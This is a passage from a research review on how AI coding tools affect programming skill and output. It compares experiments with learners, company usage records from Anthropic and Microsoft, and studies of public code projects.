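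The course had 45 exercises across seven 90-minute training sessions. For each exercise, learners first wrote a program and then changed it to do something slightly different. The Codex group could use the model only for the first part, where they scored 80%, compared with 44% for the others. They did at least as well as the others when changing the programs by hand.

The day after training ended, both groups took a test without Codex and scored about the same at writing programs (61% and 63%). A week later the Codex group scored 59% and the others 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Codex group's lead came from learners who had done well on an earlier test using Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. Among them, the Codex group scored 86% and the others 63%. Among learners who had done badly on the Scratch test, the scores were 34% and 36%,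 so Codex had no measurable effect on them.

Four differences could explain why these learners kept up when the adults did not:

| Study | Learners | AI | Practice | Who wrote the code | AI users' later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Developers new to Trio | Chat assistant, GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | The developer chose | About 15 to 17 points lower |
| *(Im)Paired Programming* | Computer-science students | Agent, GPT-4.1 | Up to 50 minutes | Mostly the agent | About 17 points lower than with a restricted chatbot |
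| Bergh and Vassar | First-year students | ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 | Up to 30 minutes | The student chose | 12 points lower, then 13 after two days |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Ages 10 to 17, new to written code | Code generator, Codex | Seven 90-minute sessions | Codex wrote many first versions, and learners changed them by hand | No clear difference after a day or a week |

The most convincing explanation is the amount of code that learners still wrote. Codex users submitted its code unchanged in more than a third of the first-part exercises and did not use Codex at all in about a quarter. In the second part, they had to work on the code themselves, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that the learners may have learned Python mainly from that work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers who used AI for explanations also had to think about the code, and they scored about as well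 as people without AI.

Longer training may also have helped, since a child who understood none of the generated code in the first session had six more sessions to learn. Instructors also commented on wrong answers and sent them back. Age seems a less likely explanation, but no study has varied one of these factors while keeping the others the same. A further trial could give every beginner an agent and require only half of them to change each program by hand. The 2023 result may also be slightly too favourable, because the analysis left out the 21 of 90 children who did not finish.

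Results from ordinary assignments are also mixed. In a small class experiment, *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), students with ChatGPT did about as well as those without it on questions about one assignment's concepts and better on questions about another's.

### Evidence from whole courses

None of these experiments followed learners for months. The longest gap between practice and a test was a week, and most participants practised for less than an hour. A drop in scores after one exercise could grow over a course, or disappear as students meet the same ideas again. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a review of AI-personalised teaching in computer science that found most studies lasted a single semester and left long-term retention largely unknown.

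Long trials are hard to run, partly because some participants don't stay in their assigned groups. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Most of the evidence over longer periods therefore comes from course records, which don't involve random assignment.

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) compared an introductory course that permitted AI with two earlier semesters. Exam scores differed by at most about 2%, which could be chance, but students also had to discuss their code in interviews, which may have made them study it. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaires, AI conversations and assessment records from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 classes of an introductory Python course. All three classes had AI, so we can't tell from the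 records how the students would have done without it.

Homework and exam records are also consistent with the more worrying experiments. *Argus* (2026) describes a system that scores how much a student's homework looks like the work of a language model. In spring 2026, students with higher scores tended to do worse on both midterms (correlations of about −0.52) and the final (−0.31). Relying on AI may have stopped them learning, but students who were already struggling may also have turned to AI more often.

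The evidence from school mathematics is stronger and covers longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an online mathematics course. After ChatGPT arrived, students working unsupervised spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later remembered less of that material in supervised tests. Both results make a lasting loss in programming skill more believable, though neither study measured it.

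The programming experiments also used models that are now old. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people can finish a task while paying even less attention to the code. But newer models may explain code better, which would help people who ask for explanations. GPT-4o could already write the full answer to both Trio exercises, so a stronger model would have added little on that task except better explanations.

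### Which knowledge people will still need

Programmers may no longer need some of the knowledge that these tests measured. Most programmers today cannot write the machine instructions their compiler produces, yet they do good work. Anthropic expects low-level skills such as remembering syntax to matter less as AI writes more code. If so, it matters little that many agent and ChatGPT users forgot the exact wording of a function.

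The reply is weaker for debugging and for understanding what code is meant to do. An agent is less reliable than a compiler, so the accountant whose script matches payments to the wrong customers needs a way to find out. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) argues that students still need a strong conceptual understanding of software, and that they used to develop it by writing code. If that is right, people can't skip writing code and still gain that understanding unless teachers find another way to develop it.

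Working programmers also report getting less of this practice. In the survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they said that with AI they stepped through code in a debugger less often, read less documentation, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also said they found and fixed bugs about as often as before. They may be getting the same results with less understanding, or those bugs may not have required the understanding they lost.

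Testing the reply would require measuring the quality of the software people produce with AI, because quizzes without AI measure how they would manage if they lost it. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to spend several months either writing code themselves, with AI to explain it, or delegating the code to agents. Both groups would then use the same current agent to build a program and maintain it for some months. The researchers would count the faults left in the program, including those that don't show up in normal use, and time how long people took to recover when the agent failed.

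If the people who had delegated produced equally sound software, they would not have needed the knowledge they missed, at least for that kind of program. If they left more hidden faults, their lower quiz scores would have been an early sign that this knowledge mattered. The answer could change with the next model, so researchers would need to repeat the final stage with newer agents.

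## What usage records show about experience and success

Few experiments last long enough to show the effects of months of practice. AI companies have records of people using their tools for months or years, covering far more people than any trial. But these people chose whether to use the tool, what to use it for and when to give up. To protect privacy, company researchers usually have an AI model process the conversations and classify each as successful or not, and they see only the totals.

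Some of these studies measure experience by tenure, meaning the time or number of sessions since a person began using the tool. Others estimate how well the person understands the task, regardless of how long they have used AI.

### Six months of using Claude

Anthropic (2026), in *Learning curves*, took conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up for its AI model Claude at least six months earlier with everyone who had joined since. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. (Anthropic's summary gives this as a 10% higher success rate, which is a relative figure.)

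Some of the gap arose because the two groups used Claude for different tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing particular companies, the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after further adjustments for the model used, the country and the type of use. These figures cover every kind of conversation, and only 35% of conversations on Claude's website involved computing and mathematical tasks, so they are weak evidence about programming in particular.

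Anthropic thinks people may be getting better through practice, but it also lists reasons the gap could exist without any learning. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and work with Git, and those with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores. Comparing people within a task removes only part of this difference, because two people who both ask for a company valuation may know different amounts about finance.

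People who gave up are also missing from the data. Suppose half of new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, for an average of 60%. If a tenth of the first group and seven-tenths of the second leave within six months, the average among those who remain rises 5 points to 65%, although nobody has improved.

Using Claude to judge success adds another problem, because its judgment is based only on what people write. Each additional year of use was associated with prompts that took almost one more year of schooling to understand. If longer-standing users also state their goals more clearly, Claude may be more likely to rate their conversations as successful, even if newer users were just as satisfied. The bias could also run the other way, since a detailed request sets more requirements that an answer can visibly fail to meet.

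Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same people from their first day, including those who later leave. If the people who stay already do better in their first week than those who leave, that part of the gap is a selection effect. If they improve later, comparing them with newcomers using the same model would show whether a better model explains the improvement. Anthropic expects to separate these effects better as its data accumulate.

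### Following the same people

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, between April and September 2024. It included only people who had not used the assistant in the previous three months, so they were probably new to it. The study grouped them by how many days they used the assistant, then compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

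The most frequent users completed more tasks, wrote longer sentences and brought more professional work, but they differed from other users from the start. Over each person's history, task completion rose by only 0–2% and sentence length by 6–10%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes.

The average across all users changed about three times as much as individuals did, because people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. Comparing only the April and September averages would therefore overstate how much people learned.

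The number of different purposes and subjects people brought to the assistant also fell by about 10–30% over their time using it. Hicke and Tomlinson cite research on a different collection of chats, which found that the way people phrase requests settles within their first three to five conversations. If people form habits with coding agents as quickly, they could stop improving within days while still using the agent badly. More unguided practice would then do little for them, though a course or a colleague's example might help.

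This is weak evidence about programmers. Programming made up about 5% of light users' conversations and 9% of heavy users', and a chatbot's answer gives less feedback than a program that fails to run. The measure of completion was also unreliable. Two people who labelled the same sample of conversations agreed on only 62%, and the model that labelled the rest often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had only said hello. Errors like these can hide small improvements, but they would also have blurred the differences between light and heavy users, which were still clear.

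Bing Copilot's users may have learned less than Claude's users because they used it mostly to look things up. Still, the result makes it more likely that much of Anthropic's 5-point gap already existed on the first day.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People change how they supervise coding agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who began using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40%.

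More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People who had completed about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is one instruction and the work the agent does in response. Users who let the agent run without approving every step have more need to interrupt it when it goes wrong. The most common reason was to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

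This looks like learning, because knowing when to stop an agent is part of tool skill. But Anthropic gives other possible reasons. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Turning off approval requests takes no skill, and some of those who did it may have just found the requests annoying.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Anthropic published these figures on 18 February 2026, so anyone in the data with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day since signing up. The start of the curve includes everyone, but the end includes only these very heavy users, who may have trusted agents more from their first session.

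Changing how people supervise AI does not necessarily improve the results. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, during those months, which could explain both changes even if the staff learned nothing.

The approval figures also describe an older default. On 14 August 2026, new sessions on most non-enterprise plans stopped requiring users to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

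Frequent correction is a normal part of successful work with coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's work or corrected it after about 46% of prompts. Yet across all the agents, a model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, and human raters gave similar scores to a sample of 100 sessions. Counting corrections as failures would therefore make attentive users look unsuccessful.

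Even public records like these may leave out the worst sessions. The recorded sessions had an average success score of 73. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned without being recorded, and each would have scored zero, the true average would be 59. If beginners abandon sessions more often than veterans do, leaving those sessions out would also make beginners look more successful than they are.

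### Expertise at the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how well people understood their task. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work.

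A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

The rating applies to one task rather than to a person, so the same person can be a novice in one session and an expert in the next. A senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust counts as a novice. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must follow and notice the month-end case it gets wrong.

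Anthropic calls this quality "domain expertise", but the rating combines several kinds of knowledge. The accountant knows the problem, while the Rust beginner lacks engineering knowledge. Knowing what to ask an agent to check is partly skill in using the tool.

Anthropic's strictest outcome measure is "verified success". The model must rate the person's goal as achieved, and the transcript must contain at least one firm sign of success, such as passing tests, commits (changes saved to the project's history) that match the work, or the user saying outright that it succeeded. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

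| Outcome | Sessions rated novice | Sessions with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

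A session counted as troubled if the transcript contained strong evidence of a problem, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. A troubled session counted as abandoned if it then failed without producing any code.

Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, which raised verified success by at least 13 percentage points. Moving from intermediate to expert added at most 5 more. These comparisons are between sessions that took place in the same month, covered the same subject, and involved the same kind of work with similar estimated value. The users compared were also either all in software jobs or all outside them. Experts therefore didn't do better merely because they chose easier work or started using Claude Code when the models were better.

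The results for troubled sessions are harder to interpret, because experts got into trouble less often and on more difficult problems. The average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the scale to the top. Harder problems should be harder to recover from, so the results would understate experts' advantage. But a novice who gets stuck on a routine problem may be unusually confused even for a novice, in which case the results would overstate that advantage.

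Experts also got more work out of each instruction. In a typical expert session, one prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words in a novice session. Much of this gap came from differences in the tasks. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 41% and 63% more over the four steps from novice to expert.

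### Clear prompts as a sign of expertise

This study's main weakness is that the model rated expertise from the same transcript it used to judge success. Precise directions make a person look like an expert, and they also help the agent whether or not that person is one. Suppose an accountant and a trainee who doesn't know accounting give Claude the same precise reconciliation rules, which the trainee copied from a manual. Both would look like experts, and both would probably succeed.

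A session's outcome can also affect the user's expertise rating. If Claude misunderstands a reasonable request and the user writes "still broken" five times, the user may get a lower rating.

Telling Claude to run the tests makes a person look more expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of verified success. A novice whose script works equally well doesn't get a verified success if they close the window without testing it or thanking Claude. The looser measure avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require such evidence. It still shows a large gap, with about 23% of novice sessions failing to achieve even partial success, compared with 8–9% of sessions rated intermediate or above.

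Researchers could avoid the circularity by testing people's knowledge separately, as Thorgeirsson and colleagues did at ETH Zurich. People who scored higher on knowledge tended to build better apps, but so did people who wrote clearer prompts, so it is unclear how much of Anthropic's gap comes from knowledge and how much from clear writing.

The answer affects how long people need to learn. A few days of practice might be enough if a novice could reach the intermediate level by writing more precise requests and asking for tests. It could take months or longer if the novice first has to understand bank reconciliation well enough to know what to ask for. Researchers could test this by giving one group of novices a short lesson in writing requests, another a short lesson in the subject, and a third no lesson, then comparing the software they produce.

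### Occupation and seniority

People outside software did almost as well as software professionals. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The software group had at least partial success 89% of the time, and everyone else 88%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group.

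Claude could infer the person's occupation in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents they mentioned. Anthropic told it not to treat programming as evidence of a software job, so a lawyer writing a script to find missing clauses in contracts still counted as a lawyer.

Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software professionals. Their experience delegating to people may help them direct an agent. But Anthropic points out that managers may also be more likely to tell Claude when it has done what they wanted, and that confirmation counts as evidence of success.

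A job title doesn't reliably show what someone knows about a task. A lawyer can usually spot a missing clause, while a software engineer may be working in an unfamiliar language. This helps explain why success in these records varies little with occupation but a lot with expertise. However, the lawyers who use Claude Code are not typical. Some can probably program, and others may choose small tasks that suit the tool. The 5-point gap therefore doesn't show that a randomly chosen lawyer would do nearly as well as an engineer on the engineer's work.

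The records also can't show what happened to the software afterwards. A session can end successfully and still add faults that only an engineer would notice, which could make the gap between occupations look smaller than it is. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 potential security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written entirely by people and 0.15 for those written by both. An automatic scanner flagged these vulnerabilities, and it can raise false alarms. The agents may also have written riskier kinds of code.

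Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, looked at another kind of experience, seniority at work, which they inferred from the job titles of people whose employers pay for OpenAI's tools. At every level of seniority, the coding agent Codex accounted for a growing share of the text and code people generated with those tools. Writing new code was especially common among early-career workers and contractors, while managers and executives used Codex more for documents and other written work. But people at every level did a wide mix of tasks, so Johnston and colleagues warn against concluding that juniors simply write code and seniors manage. These figures cover adoption and choice of task, so they can't show whether senior staff get better results.

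### Why fluent users meet more failures

Skilled users can also appear to fail more often. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 26,958 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who had free access to OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation, meaning how skilfully they worked with the AI, on four levels from minimal to high. The study did not measure whether users understood the subject they asked about, so fluency here is closer to tool skill than to expertise as Anthropic measured it.

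The main results leave out two large groups of unusual conversations, one of them from a chatbot in an online game. Among the remaining conversations, 64% of the high-fluency ones contained at least one sign of failure, compared with 24% of the minimal-fluency ones.

Fluent users attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. They also noticed a larger share of the AI's failures. A failure was "visible" if the conversation openly showed it, such as when the user objected, and "invisible" if the AI fell short and nobody commented. For the least fluent users, 86% of failures were entirely invisible, compared with 22% for the most fluent.

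Potts and Sudhof count a conversation as successful only if it contains no sign of failure. If a user spots a mistake and gets it partly fixed, the conversation still counts as a failure. Fluent users may therefore have got what they wanted in some of the 64% of their conversations that count as failures. Anthropic's Claude Code study judged whether the person achieved their goal, so a session could contain several errors and still count as a success. This difference is one reason more skilled users look worse in Potts and Sudhof's study and better in Anthropic's.

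Potts and Sudhof estimated the separate effects of fluency and task complexity on the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Each step up the fluency scale raised the log of the odds by 0.111, and each point of complexity lowered it by 0.517. High fluency is three steps above minimal fluency, which multiplies the odds by e^(3 × 0.111), or about 1.4. The typical high-fluency task was also 1.6 points more complex than the typical minimal-fluency task, which multiplies the odds by e^(−1.6 × 0.517), or about 0.44. So fluent users did better than others on comparable tasks, but they chose harder tasks, which more than cancelled out the advantage.

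The estimate for fluency is less certain than this calculation makes it look. It also adjusts for conversation length, but people write more messages both when they are persistent and when the AI keeps getting things wrong. Comparing conversations of equal length could therefore hide some of the benefit of persistence or show a benefit that doesn't exist.

Some of the findings also follow from how the model rated fluency. Potts and Sudhof report that 93% of high-fluency conversations were collaborative, with the user questioning and refining the answers, compared with under 1% of minimal-fluency ones. Refining answers was one of the behaviours used to rate fluency, so this difference is unsurprising. A better test would be to teach some people to question the AI's answers and see whether they finish more tasks than people who weren't taught to.

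Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat is not typical of AI use. Its users most closely resemble Bing Copilot's heaviest users, and much of the later data looks like automated use. The oldest models in the sample date from the GPT-3.5 era, so people had more mistakes to catch than they would with a current model. Potts and Sudhof don't follow individuals, so their results can't show how long people take to become fluent.

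### How the findings fit together

In these records, success varies more with understanding of the task than with time spent using the tool. Six months of using Claude was associated with a success rate 3 to 5 percentage points higher, while intermediate users of Claude Code achieved at least partial success about 14 points more often than novices. The two studies covered different products and defined success differently, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. Other findings also suggest that longer use makes little difference. Individual Bing Copilot users showed only small changes, and METR found no clear trend over 50 hours with Cursor.

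Experience with the tool may still affect some outcomes more than others. If people used their growing skill to attempt harder tasks, their success rate per conversation would not rise. Longer-term users of Claude did bring tasks that require more education, and they succeeded more often at the same kind of task. An experienced user might also finish in one session what used to take three, which a success rate per session would not reflect. Output per engineer could capture that improvement, but it has other problems as a measure.

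The step from novice to intermediate is encouraging for people who already know the problem they want to solve. An accountant who wants a reconciliation script already knows accounting, and so may start at the intermediate level or above. The accountant still has to learn to state the rules precisely and check the result. Someone who knows neither accounting nor programming first needs a working grasp of the problem, but apparently doesn't need an expert's mastery to get most of the benefit in a single session.

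None of these studies measures how long that step takes. The novices and intermediates in Anthropic's study were mostly different people doing different tasks, and the study didn't follow anyone from novice to intermediate. An intermediate rating on one task is also a much lower standard than working independently as an engineer. A typical session has about four turns, whereas an engineer may be responsible for the same system for years.

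Better models could make the step shorter by supplying more of the knowledge that users lack. Anthropic writes that a declining advantage for experts would be a sign of this. Over the seven months it studied, success rates rose for both software professionals and everyone else, but the gap between them stayed at 5 points. The newer models seem to have helped both groups about equally, so they had not yet reduced whatever advantage a software background still gives.

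## Company records and surveys after adoption

Employers can compare how much work people finish before and after they start using an AI tool. They usually count merged pull requests, which are code changes the team has accepted. If using the tool well takes practice, the extra output should grow in the weeks after adoption. But other factors can also cause or hide this growth.

### Why output might rise, hold steady or fade

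Suppose a developer merges 10 pull requests a month without an agent and 12 in the first month with one. The table shows what the following months would look like under each of three explanations.

| Later output | Learning | Novelty | Accumulating code problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 15 | The developer is getting better with the agent | Does not explain the rise | Few so far, or growing skill outweighs them |
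| Stays at 12 | The developer learned quickly, or practice makes no difference | The gain did not depend on early enthusiasm | Few so far, or growing skill offsets them |
| Falls to 10 | Any improvement is too small to prevent the fall | The developer has lost interest and uses the agent less | The developer still uses the agent, but the code has become harder to change |

Records of how much developers use AI can help explain why their output falls after an early gain. If the gain came from novelty, use should fall too. If bad code is slowing the developer down, use may continue, and the gain should return when the developer starts a new project. A rise in output is harder to interpret because it could come from learning or from a better model. A better model helps only the people who use it, so its effect looks like learning even when researchers compare users with non-users.

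### Microsoft's rollout of two agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three authors work. In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the latter made by GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The engineers had already used Copilot in their code editors for years, so the study measures what agents added to older AI tools.

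The researchers studied engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had recently been merging code. They used the output of engineers who never used the agents to predict how much this group would have merged without them, based on how the two groups' output had compared over the previous 15 months. Through 29 April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found almost no effect, as expected. This check can't rule out that something else changed for adopters in January, such as their projects getting busier.

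The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April. The intervals around these figures overlap widely, so the drop could be chance, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that the gain lasted. The figures don't show the steady rise that months of learning would produce, but they are too noisy to rule out a change of 10 points in either direction. The study compared whole periods (the first week, the rest of January, February, and March to April), so learning that took only a few days would not show up. Some engineers had already had Claude Code since late 2025, so 5 January was not everyone's first day with it.

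The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. This is weak evidence about whether engineers improve with practice, because a week of heavy use may come before a week of light use. The agent may not account for the whole difference, since an engineer who takes two days' leave has fewer days to use an agent and less time to merge code.

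Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 25% more in weeks when they used it, while those who used only Claude Code merged 11% more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that people used the two agents for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's systems better. If the kind of work can make that much difference, a change of a few percentage points over time is weak evidence that engineers became more skilled.

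The benefit also varied by career stage. Mid-level engineers merged 21% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and junior engineers and senior managers gained more. People who were new to Microsoft or had been there longest also gained more than those in between. The estimate was especially large for people in their first year, but new hires usually speed up anyway as they learn the codebase. The researchers left out anyone with less than six months at the company, which may not have been enough to remove this effect.

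### Trying a new tool and keeping it

Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor in the previous 13 weeks were more likely to try Copilot CLI but slightly less likely to keep using it. Their odds of trying it were 49% to 83% higher than other engineers', rising with the number of days they had used the editor version. Among engineers who tried Copilot CLI, those who had used the editor version had 12% to 15% lower odds of keeping it. If half of the other engineers kept it, 46% or 47% of the editor users would.

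Murphy-Hill and colleagues think earlier users had a familiar tool to go back to. This explanation resembles Jovanovic and Nyarko's economic model, in which people who are good with an old technology gain less by switching. But it does not show that experience with the editor made people worse at using the agent. An engineer counted as keeping Copilot CLI if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days, so someone who used it well for one big job a week would have counted as dropping it.

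Colleagues seemed to matter more than experience with AI in whether engineers tried Copilot CLI. Engineers' odds of trying it were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the people under their manager's manager had recently used it as when none had. They may have copied one another, or similar people may work together.

Among engineers who tried the agent, those who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of continuing to use it than those who had created none. A company that looks only at continuing users will therefore see people who were already unusually productive, and could wrongly credit practice for their output.

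### A company that wanted to double its output

The best evidence about practice comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Average output rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

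AI explains only part of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using colleagues in the same months to adjust for changes that affected everyone. They estimated that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and that the gain reached 46% at the amount of use typical by April 2026. They measured accumulated use by L, the number of lines AI had written for the developer up to the previous month. In their model, output is proportional to:

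(1 + L)^0.025

With this formula, the first 1,000 AI-written lines raise output by 19%, and the next 9,000 raise it by only 6%. This is a power curve, like the one psychologists proposed for practice. But the researchers chose that shape in advance, so the result doesn't show that learning slows down in this way. Causation could also run the other way, since developers who produce more for any reason accumulate more AI-written lines.

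The monthly estimates look less like gradual learning. The average gain levelled off after the first month of use, and was 32% at three months, 27% at six and 41% at nine. The heaviest quarter of users had roughly tripled their output by the first month and stayed near that level through the ninth. Average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Few people could triple their output through a month's practice, so the heavy users probably differed in other ways, such as having work that suited AI.

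The overall effect is also uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. He, Agarwal and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

They also tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each of three new models came out, and found no clear sign of it. But only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last release, so they could have missed a real improvement.

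The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed about the same. Developers gained 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be chance. METR's 2025 trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in old, large projects.

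### Gains that faded after Cursor adoption

In public projects, early gains have disappeared within months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. The increase in commits shrank to 14.5% in the second month, and after that there was no clear gain in either measure. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% on average, a measure of code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed high.

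Worse code could partly explain why the gain faded, because complicated code takes longer to change. But He, Miller and colleagues calculated that complexity would have to triple, or warnings rise fivefold, to cancel the benefit of Cursor, and the actual increases were much smaller. They therefore think many developers also became frustrated and used Cursor less or gave it up.

Projects still showed a gain in months when someone edited the Cursor settings file. This supports the paper's explanation, although people are also more likely to edit settings when they are busy with a project. The file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so most of the gain could disappear if one person lost interest. Developers who continued using it might have kept improving without changing the average much.

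Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) as another study of public projects in which a large early gain faded. They suggest that Microsoft's gain lasted because its engineers had newer tools, and because the average for a whole project can fall as use spreads from enthusiasts to less interested colleagues. Microsoft's 24% figure avoids that second problem because it comes from one fixed group of early users. Volunteers on public projects can also drop a tool more easily than employees whose managers want them to use it.

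The Microsoft study did not measure code quality, and four months may be too short for bad code to slow down a large company. Its result therefore doesn't rule out a later decline.

Some of the loss of quality may be avoidable. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links written instructions for agents, stored with a project's code, to a smaller loss of quality after adoption. Writing good instructions is part of tool skill. Having an instruction file is not enough, since every project in the Cursor study had one.

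### Which developers gained

Daniotti et al. (2026) found gains only among experienced developers. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions, then applied it to more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers made to public projects between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

Daniotti et al. estimated AI's effect on output by comparing the same American developers at different times. Going from no AI use to using it for 29% of their code was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers and not statistically significant for early-career developers. Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced users.

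Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers may be quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, which would make engineering knowledge and AI complements. More practice with AI is unlikely to explain the gap, since seniors used it less, at least as a share of their code.

Studies inside companies differ on whether junior developers gain more from AI than their more experienced colleagues. Junior developers gained more than experienced ones in the company trials of autocomplete, and at Microsoft they gained more than mid-level engineers. At the company that wanted to double its output, engineers at different levels had gains too similar to tell apart, and managers gained most.

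The settings may explain some of this. A junior employee usually gets suitably sized tasks and has colleagues who catch mistakes, while a beginner on a public project may have neither. The data from public projects also end before agents such as Claude Code came out, and newer tools may supply more of the knowledge that juniors lack. Errors in detecting AI-written code probably made the estimated gains too small, so the true effect for early-career developers may not be zero.

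### Following developers for months and years

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of records from the code editors of 400 AI users and 400 non-users. The AI users wrote much more code but also deleted much more. They pasted in more code from elsewhere and switched more often between the editor and other programs.

More deletion could mean that people were throwing away bad suggestions, or that AI had made it easy to try something and start again. To find out whether they were learning, researchers would need to know how much of the remaining code was useful and whether that share grew.

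Sergeyuk and colleagues also surveyed 62 developers who had used AI. The developers reported higher productivity but little change in how often they edited code or switched between tasks. Developers may not notice such changes in themselves, just as those in METR's trial misjudged their speed. But the survey went to a separate panel of volunteers, who may have worked differently from the developers in the records.

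Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025 for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, and 95 people completed both surveys. Most said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and over the six months their work shifted modestly from creating code towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe call directing AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes "supervisory engineering work".

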